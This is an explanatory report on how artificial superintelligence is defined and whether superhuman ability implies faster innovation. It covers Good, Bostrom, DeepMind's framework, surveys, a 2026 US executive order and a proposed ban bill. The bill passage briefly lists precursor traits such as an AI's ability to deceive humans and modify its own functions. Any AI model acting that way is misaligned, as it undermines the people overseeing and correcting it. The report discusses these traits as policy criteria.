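# Artificial Superintelligence: Its Definitions, and Whether Outperforming Humans at Everything Means Faster Innovation

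## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans across virtually all domains, from mathematics and medicine to law and management. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and examines how AI might develop from there to ASI.

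Much of the interest in ASI comes from the claim that it would speed up science and technology. The argument is that a machine that does everything better than people also does research better, and since computers run faster than brains, it will invent and discover faster too. Part of this follows from the definition of "superintelligence", but the rest depends on facts about hardware, experiments and how research works.

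### Good's machine and Bostrom's timescales

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the first half of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

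Good expected better machines to design still better machines, a feedback loop he called an "intelligence explosion". Apart from that loop, nothing in his inference concerns speed. The definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than humans, but it may still take ten years to produce a design.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his inference, which only concerns what the machine could do if it existed. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be worth building, because having children is a simpler way to produce a human brain. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent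 one for double the cost.

In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, that repeats Good's conclusion and adds speed to it. In the transcript on the subtitling platform Amara, he calls machine intelligence the last invention humanity will ever need to make. He says machines will then be better than people at inventing and will do it "on digital timescales". He describes the result as a "telescoping of the future", in which technologies that humans might have developed eventually, such as cures for ageing or the uploading of minds into computers, could arrive "possibly quite rapidly". His reasons for expecting digital speed are that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and that signals travel faster in computers than along nerve fibres. These reasons concern the machine's components, so "possibly" is a fair hedge.

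In an earlier essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than humans. This follows from his definition of superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. He also made a point about hardware, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. His claim that human brain power is, arguably, the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation is a judgement about history and economics, which no definition can settle.

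### The argument in six steps

In this report, a task is any piece of work with a standard of success. It may take seconds, like adding up a restaurant bill, or years, like restoring an old house.

1. *ASI outperforms humans at every task.* This is false if "virtually all domains" leaves gaps and some task that research needs falls into one of them.
2. *Research consists of tasks.* This is false if good research also depends on things that are not pieces of work with a standard of success, such as trust between collaborators.
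3. *So ASI outperforms humans at research.* Given the first two premises, this could still be false if excellence at each task separately did not add up to excellence at the whole.
4. *Digital hardware lets ASI do that work in less time.* This is false if a superintelligent system needs so much computation for each step of thought that it runs no faster than a person.
5. *The time taken by cognitive work sets the pace of innovation.* This is false if most of the calendar goes on experiments, construction, approval or waiting for other people.
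6. *So ASI innovates faster than humans do.* This has no support of its own, and it could be false if premise 4 or premise 5 fails, even for a machine that does better research than anyone alive.

Steps 1 to 3 are Good's inference applied to research instead of machine design. Premise 1 nearly repeats the definition of ASI, so the steps look safe, but the difference between "every task" and "virtually all" matters more than it seems to. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems may well have jagged abilities, far above the human level on some tasks and not on others. Even one gap, which would hardly matter in a list of a thousand unrelated skills, would matter a great deal in research if most projects needed the missing skill, such as telling whether an odd measurement is a discovery or a faulty sensor.

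The argument depends heavily on premise 5, but Bostrom's case for it is short. His 2009 essay supports it by pointing out that every invention, idea and theory has passed through a human intellect. This shows that thinking is necessary, but not that it is the slowest part, just as a baker handles every loaf but the time in the oven still determines when the bread is ready.

In his talk, Bostrom compares Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 lexical tokens, with the physicist Ed Witten, and argues that relatively minor changes in the brain account for the advance from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental missiles. This is a strong reason to think that better minds greatly widen the range of things a species can invent, but it doesn't show how long each invention takes.

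Even if thinking did set the pace, keeping up the rate of progress in a field can require more and more research effort and money. Genewein and colleagues describe how this rising requirement works against what AI adds to research. The long-run outcome depends on which of the two grows faster, and they consider the difference hard to measure reliably in the early phase. An ASI could think much faster than any human and still need more thought for each new result in an old field than for the last.

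### What the terms mean

Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It could take over the bookkeeping one week and the travel bookings the next, and do both about as well as most people would. They require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It would have to keep better books than an accountancy firm and also plan a better timetable than a railway's whole planning office. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because, like a pocket calculator, it is good at only one thing.

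The terms that deal with time are easiest to see in a restaurant kitchen.

**Serial speed** is how fast one copy of a system completes a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. A cook making onion soup has to slice the onions before browning them and brown them before adding the stock. A cook with higher serial speed finishes the soup sooner.

**Throughput** is the total work that all copies of a system complete per unit of time. If one cook takes an hour to make a soup, twenty cooks with twenty pots have twenty times the throughput, but each soup still takes an hour.

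Digital machines can gain in both ways. Genewein and colleagues list faster sequential computation and more parallel computation as ways to speed up a machine's internal processing. They add that operators can copy an AI system without loss, including everything in its memory, so a new copy needs no further training. The two gains help with different problems. Faster sequential computation helps with a forty-step proof in which each step builds on the last, while extra copies do little except try other routes at the same time. Copies are more useful to a laboratory that wants to run ten thousand separate simulations.

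Good already recognized that a machine with fast parts might not think equally fast. He expected computers to reach a pulse speed about a million times that of the brain, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. His reason was that the brain has billions of neurons and works in parallel far beyond any computer of his day. He allowed that a machine with reliable components might manage with fewer operations, since neurons are unreliable. On his main view, though, a machine could use up much of its advantage in pulse speed making up for the brain's advantage in numbers. The same caution applies to Bostrom's million-fold figure for artificial neurons, because it compares individual components, while premise 4 requires a comparison between finished pieces of thinking.

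**Thinking share** is the fraction of a project's calendar time spent on cognitive work rather than on waiting for experiments, construction, approval or other people. Suppose a baker spends one hour working out the proportions for a new sourdough recipe, and the dough then takes 23 hours to rise and bake. The thinking share is one twenty-fourth, or about 4 per cent. If she could work out the proportions instantly, the bread would still take 23 hours. Solving a crossword is almost all thinking, so someone who thinks ten times as fast finishes in close to a tenth of the time. Premise 5 in effect assumes that innovation has a similarly high thinking share.

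**Innovation rate** is the number of new, checked and usable results or technologies that appear per unit of calendar time. For the restaurant, it might be the number of new dishes the cooks make, taste and find fit to serve each year, excluding recipes they haven't tried.

### An idea, a checked result and a technology in use

People use "innovation" for different things, including ideas, checked results and technologies in use. An idea is a proposal that may turn out to be wrong, such as a conjecture, a design for a bridge, or a molecule that might treat a disease. It becomes a checked result when it passes a suitable test. A conjecture needs a proof that other mathematicians have gone through, and a molecule needs trials in patients. A technology in use is something that people have gone on to make and adopt.

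Official statistics count a new idea or invention as an innovation only once somebody has put it into active use or made it available for others to use. This definition comes from the OECD's *Concepts for measuring innovation* (2018), a chapter of the Oslo Manual, which is an international guide to measuring innovation. The OECD adds that the economic and social effects of inventions depend on how widely they spread, and that new knowledge is difficult to transfer because the recipient has to learn it. Faster invention does not remove the delay caused by learning as long as the recipients are human.

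The claim about ASI can therefore be true for ideas but false for technologies. Ideas come mostly from thinking, so we can expect a faster thinker to have more of them in a year. How quickly it produces checked results depends heavily on how they are checked. Genewein and colleagues' list of what today's AI systems have done includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Most of the checking for the Lean manuscripts also runs at machine speed, although a person may still want to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The list also includes "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logical puzzles. These refutations remain ideas until somebody establishes that they are correct, however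 quickly a machine wrote them.

After its trials, a new drug must still be approved and manufactured, and doctors must learn when to prescribe it. A machine that proposed a thousand promising molecules a day would greatly increase the supply of ideas, but the drugs available in pharmacies might change little for some years.

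## How superintelligence is defined

Anyone who claims that a machine outperforms people has to specify which tasks count, which people the machine has to beat, by how much, and whether time and cost matter. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates and glasses better than most people do, but it ruins copper pans, so whether it outperforms them depends on the tasks. An experienced hotel porter may get the glasses cleaner than the dishwasher does. The difference may be obvious or too small to notice. A dishwasher can also take two hours over a load that a person would wash by hand in twenty minutes, which matters only if someone is waiting for the plates.

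Definitions of superintelligence differ on all four points, and several leave at least one open. Time matters most for the claim that ASI would innovate faster than people. If a definition includes speed, part of that claim is true by definition, and the uncertainty shifts to whether anyone can build a machine that meets it. If a definition leaves speed out, a machine could qualify as superintelligent and still do research more slowly than people.

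### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This loosely specifies the tasks (practically every field), the comparison group (the best individuals) and the margin ("much smarter"). It doesn't mention time or cost.

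Bostrom refers to time when he explains what the definition excludes. He wrote that neither a company nor the scientific community is a superintelligence, even though both can do things that no individual can. One of his reasons was that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps a similar definition but distinguishes three forms. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom imagines a copy of a human mind running on a computer at ten thousand times normal speed. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of unbroken thought.

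A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that can be divided into parts and worked on at the same time. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. He compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals, which lack some human abilities and would not gain them by thinking for longer.

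Suppose all three had to decipher an ancient script that nobody can read. The speed superintelligence would try, within a week, every approach a good scholar might try in a century. It is the only one of the three that has high serial speed by definition. The collective superintelligence would assign thousands of scholars to separate inscriptions and pool their findings. This gives it high throughput, which helps if the inscriptions can be studied separately. The quality superintelligence might notice a pattern that no human scholar would ever see, and it need not think faster than a person to do so.

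Bostrom argued that each of the three forms of superintelligence could, given enough time, develop the technology to create the other two. If so, all three could eventually achieve the same things, but we can't infer from this how soon they would do so.

### Which tasks count

Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates general systems on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A machine that could design a hospital's plumbing but not install it could therefore still reach the top level. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, similarly refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done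 safely, and strong public support.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a broader definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include physical work, such as fitting pipes, as well as designing the piping system.

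The same survey shows that "every task" can be hard to interpret. In the researchers' combined forecast, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50 per cent by 2047, but the chance of full automation of labour did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Yet an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

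The two wordings may have led researchers to imagine different things, since survey answers often depend on how questions are framed. Or many researchers may think that a job involves more than the tasks one can list. On that view, a machine might diagnose illnesses, write prescriptions and explain treatments better than any doctor, and still be unable to run a medical practice. The same doubt applies to the third step of the argument for faster innovation, from excellence at separate tasks to excellence at research as a whole.

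In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" with science in mind. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a person who works remotely by computer, and it can carry out assignments that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. "Most relevant fields" is less demanding than "virtually all domains", so a system could count as powerful AI and still be poor at some tasks, such as judging the quality of a wine or the credibility of a witness.

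### Whom the machine has to beat, and by how much

Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by the share of people each system matches. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A system at the top level, which they equate with ASI, outperforms every human. They don't specify a margin, so a system that was always just slightly better than the best person would qualify.

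The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, specifies how much better than humans an ASI must be. In the forecasting model it published at the end of 2025, the gap between an ASI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For example, if the median professional translator scores 60 points on a test and the best translator in the world scores 80, an ASI would have to score 120. This definition is ingenious, but it only works for tasks that can be scored on a meaningful scale with no upper limit. If the maximum score on the translation test is 100, no machine can meet the definition.

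The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on systems that would "significantly outperform all humans". This could mean outperforming each human separately or all of them together, which is a much higher bar. No single person can design an airliner, for example, but a company with thousands of engineers can. A single copy of a machine slightly better than the best engineer at each part of the work would outperform every individual, but it might still take centuries to finish the design. Whether the machine could compete with the company would depend on how many copies its owners could afford and how well the copies worked together.

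Genewein and colleagues also consider a system that performs at the level of a human expert, and no higher, across a broad range of tasks. They regard it as arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Its breadth alone sets it apart, because no human is an expert in everything. Such a system could be valuable for research that spans several fields, although this description doesn't imply that it would work fast.

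### Whether time and cost count

Morris and colleagues leave time and cost out of their levels. The survey definition includes cost, because it requires machines to work "more cheaply than human workers". A system that prepared a perfect tax return would fail if its electricity cost more than an accountant's fee. Cost matters for innovation because a system that was superb at research but very expensive might only be available for a handful of projects. The survey definition doesn't state a speed, although some respondents may have taken "better" to include "faster".

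Amodei's powerful AI takes in information and acts at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the computers used to train it can run millions of copies. Each copy can work alone or with others, and Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, if the work divides well. He adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the system to use its full speed, and his forecast for science accounts for such delays.

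The AI Futures Project includes speed in some of its milestones but not in others. The first major milestone in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, is a "superhuman coder", which does any coding work that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The next is an AI that can do the same for the best AI researcher's whole job. The group's definition of ASI, by contrast, is about how good the system is, and its forecasts of speed come from a separate model of how research progresses. This separation is sensible because it makes clear which part is a forecast that could be wrong.

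### A research field with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding definition. Their ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural resources available in 2010. A group that large is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also finish faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

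A team of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work. If the problem were to plan a new railway network for a continent, the ASI would have at most a year to produce a better plan. It could think very fast or run an enormous number of copies, since the definition doesn't require high serial speed. The definition also sets no limit on cost.

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups of people partly to avoid deciding what counts as one system. A single ASI might consist of millions of instances that interact with the world at the same time, as today's language models do, and comparing all of them with one person would be odd. The human standard is the best performance on each task, whether by an individual or a group of any size. If the best poet writes better sonnets than any committee, for example, the ASI has to outperform that poet.

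The table shows how the main definitions deal with the four points.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much" smarter | Left open |
| Bostrom's speed form (2014) | Everything a human intellect can do | A human intellect | None beyond speed | Much faster; cost left open |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual | Any | Left open |
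| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, including physical work | Human workers | Any | Cheaper; speed left open |
| Amodei, powerful AI | Most relevant fields | A Nobel Prize winner | "Smarter" | 10 to 100 times human speed; millions of copies |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best and the median professional | Left open |
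| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant | Left open |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Reliably better | A tenth of the time or less; cost left open |

Because this last definition includes speed, an ASI that met it would innovate faster than people on many problems. But the definition can't show that such a machine is possible. To find out whether a new wood preservative survives ten years of rain, for example, experts would put treated planks outside and wait. An ASI might think of a quicker test that predicts the result, but it could not observe ten years of weather in one year.

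A defender of the definition could fairly reply that "virtually all" leaves room for tasks like this, provided they are rare. But if they are common in medicine or engineering, a machine could meet the definition without being much faster in those fields.

Genewein and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a large margin over humans. They say that even an ASI would not be certain to cure ageing or upload human minds, two of the technologies Bostrom mentioned in his talk. A system can be far better than people at a problem and still be unable to solve it, just as an adult can jump much higher than a toddler but not over a house.

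### Why the human standard moves

Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target because what people can do depends on their tools and the knowledge available to them. An accountant with a spreadsheet can check in an hour what would have taken a clerk with a ledger several weeks, and textbooks let students learn in a term what took their authors decades to work out. So a machine that outperforms humans in one year may no longer do so a generation later, even if it works as well as ever.

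Comparing an AI with humans stops making sense if the humans can use any available tool, including the AI itself. Chess programs play far better than any human, but a grandmaster who may use one can copy its moves and play equally well, so by this standard the program isn't superhuman at chess. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could likewise, in theory, match an ASI on any task by first building one and then letting it do the task.

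The definition therefore limits the experts to the technology of 2010. They would still have computers, the internet and large scientific libraries, but they could not have built an ASI and used it to solve the problem within their ten years. The choice of 2010 is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison can also never be run, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away every tool invented since then. People would have to estimate the result from what research fields and companies achieved in earlier decades.

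Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which wouldn't need a date. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans, meaning that people can no longer improve on its work. In chess, humans were not yet obsolete when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because for some years afterward strong players with computers could still do better than computers alone.

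They reject this alternative for two reasons. The first is that it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one. If people keep finding ways to improve their own work with AI, a system could far surpass any unaided group of experts and still benefit from human help. It wouldn't be an ASI under the obsolescence definition, even though it would already have the effects that make the subject important.

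The second reason is that the definition encourages the mistake of thinking people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer contribute any useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. Diners may be unable to improve a great chef's cooking, but the chef still needs to know what they would like to eat. This is a reason to avoid the word "obsolescence" rather than a flaw in the test, which only measures performance. The first reason seems stronger.

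### Superintelligence in American law

In September 2026, the word gained an official meaning in the United States that has little to do with any of these definitions. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The reason, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the older term was first used. Trump had told the UN General Assembly the week before that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

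*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term "Super Intelligence" for now means whatever "artificial intelligence" means in an existing federal statute. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarizes the statute's definition. It covers any machine-based system that, in pursuit of objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

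This definition does not compare systems with humans. A spam filter makes decisions about email, and a film service recommends what to watch next, so both would be "Super Intelligence" in a federal report. AlphaGo would qualify too, although it only plays Go. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the change may cause confusion, because researchers use the term for systems that are better than people at every conceivable task. In American government documents written after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" therefore does not indicate how capable a system is.

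The meaning may change, because the order gives the president's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition for Congress to enact. He has to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the White House said the definition should reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". If it literally followed the frontier, the standard would move with the best machines instead of with human tools, and a system could stop qualifying just because a better one had come out.

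The deadline was 28 November 2026. No published version of the proposal had been found by the start of December, but the proposal may well exist, since Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether it will be public. Only Congress can change the statute, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Trump has said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but he didn't explain who would have to use it or how, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

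The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, defines superintelligence differently. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill counts an AI system as an artificial superintelligence if it surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or if it can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

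Because the two parts of the definition are joined by "or", a system has to meet only one of them. A system that could design a devastating virus but couldn't do basic arithmetic would fall under the ban because of the danger. So would a system that surpassed people in most fields, even if it were proven harmless. This is understandable for a ban meant to prevent catastrophes, because a machine doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. But we can infer little about innovation from the label, since the virus-designing system could legally be a superintelligence and still be of no use to an engineer or a mathematician.

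The capability part also looks easier to satisfy than most researchers' definitions, since "most fields" could mean just over half. Neither The Standard nor Roll Call reports which humans the system has to surpass. Genewein and colleagues consider current models already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough for AGI. Developers and prosecutors might therefore soon disagree about whether an existing system is illegal if the comparison is with an average person, but that dispute is likely to come later if it is with the best experts in each field. The choice matters because reckless violations of some of the law's provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

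A ban on developing superintelligence also has to take effect before anyone has built one, when nobody can test what it can do. The bill deals with this partly through what Roll Call describes as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill also sets a separate threshold based on computing power. Developers would have to pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Counting operations is much easier than measuring intelligence, but the count is a poor guide to what a system can do. The department would adjust the threshold every year.

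Neither version had become law by the time The Standard reported on them. The House had sent its version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate had sent its own to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Tasks that require being human

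Some critics doubt that "all tasks" makes sense as a standard, partly because some tasks can only be done by a human. A machine can't sit on a jury under present law, and it can't be somebody's childhood friend. If such tasks count, no machine could outperform humans at everything, however intelligent it was.

Grace and colleagues dealt with this by telling the researchers in their survey to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also asked what would be feasible rather than what people would choose to adopt. A machine might then count as better at weighing evidence even if no court would let it vote on the verdict. Other definitions get a similar result by using the phrase "virtually all" or by counting only cognitive tasks.

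These exceptions make the definitions coherent, but they can matter for innovation. Drug trials need human volunteers because they test what a drug does to people. The law may also require a human official to approve a new medicine, even if a machine could assess the evidence better. So a system could outperform people at every task included in the definitions and still need people to get a new medicine to patients.

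### Specialists instead of a general superintelligence

A more basic objection is that generality is the wrong target. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general at all. They say evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and people don't notice how much lies outside this range. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, is a co-author.

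Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only for a human and not in any objective sense, because computers now play so much better. Defining superintelligence as "better than humans" may therefore set a low bar in some fields. If people are as poor at designing proteins as they are at chess, a machine could be far better at it than every biochemist and still have discovered very little of what there is to find.

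Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to the same argument in December 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may well be right, since Musk and Hassabis are describing what is possible in principle, while the reply is about what happens in practice. The definition of ASI requires a machine to outperform humans at tasks that people care about, whether or not humans are general.

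The objection about resources is more serious. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy does better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads that energy over all of them. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers designed it for that purpose, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a different AI should do jobs such as folding laundry.

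This is good advice for engineers but a weaker objection to the concept of ASI. The theorem covers all possible problems, including a vast number that nobody would want to solve, while definitions of ASI mostly concern problems that people care about. Many of these have a lot in common, so someone who learns statistics for medicine can use it again in farming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

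Specialists can also work together. Some current models send each question to the part of the model best suited to it, and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists into larger systems. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to be a collective, and they expect operators to train specialist copies and run as many as needed. A protein specialist, a laundry specialist and several thousand others could together meet their definition, as long as the system could choose the right one for each task. It is less clear whether such a system would be good at research that falls between specialities.

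### Learning speed as an alternative standard

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't need all these skills from the start. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new ones.

One of their reasons is that nobody can test a machine on every task, because the list never ends. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", on these grounds. Any evaluation would keep needing new tests as the economy changed. They argue that a definition based on learning has an obvious measure, the time the system takes to adapt.

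This measure has the same difficulty. Someone has to choose what a system should learn before testing how fast it learns, and the result may depend on that choice. A system might master a new programming language in minutes but need months to learn how to calm a frightened horse. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, but consider the choice largely separate from their argument. Their definition still includes "any task humans can do", so it doesn't eliminate the long list either.

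Genewein and colleagues respond to the problem of the endless list by treating intelligence as a continuum, grounded in a theoretical measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. They don't think anyone has to say exactly where ASI begins, as long as it would be clearly far beyond AGI. This is precise enough for studying how AI might develop, but less suitable for a criminal law, because a company needs to know in advance whether its next model is legal.

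The emphasis on learning is still useful for understanding innovation. Researchers often face tasks nobody has done before, so a system that learned quickly could start on a new problem sooner than one that needed months of extra training, though it would not necessarily work any faster once it started.

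## Whether being better at every task means innovating faster

Being better at every task does not imply innovating faster if "better" refers only to the quality of the solution. Suppose a research institute solves ten problems a year, and a machine finds a better solution to every problem but takes five years on each. The machine outperforms the institute at every task, yet in five years it solves one problem while the institute solves fifty. If the definition includes speed, as DeepMind's does, the slow machine no longer counts as better, and faster research follows trivially as long as research is one of the tasks.

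The list of tasks can also include speed, because a task can have a deadline. "Develop a vaccine within ten years" has a standard of success, so it is a task, and so is the same job with a deadline of nine years or nine months. Suppose people need ten years to develop a vaccine that protects 80 per cent of those who receive it. A machine that outperforms them at every deadline will have a better vaccine after ten years. If its vaccine improved gradually, it must have reached 80 per cent earlier than people did, but perhaps only a day earlier. Being better at every task with a deadline therefore implies being faster, but the lead may be too small to matter.

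### A measure of intelligence without a clock

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence shows that the quality of an agent's performance can be completely independent of its speed. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Both later co-wrote the DeepMind report, which uses their measure as its theoretical background.

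In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

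An agent's score is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game, a maze or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
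- V is the total reward r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … that agent π can expect in environment μ, where r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
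- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

E contains infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally, so each is given a weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests rely on it too. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

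The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in a wide range of environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked before would score higher, because it can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere.

The formula does not measure time. It numbers the rewards by round, and the agent can take as long as it needs in each round. In the informal version of the coin game, the player has to guess before the coins settle, but the formal version has no such limit. A player who thinks for a century before each guess gets the same score as one who makes the same guesses immediately.

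Legg and Hutter deliberately left time and other resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They also accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

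This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it means we can't infer from a high score how long a discovery takes. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency, the intelligence obtained from a given amount of computation, as a separate goal for AI research.

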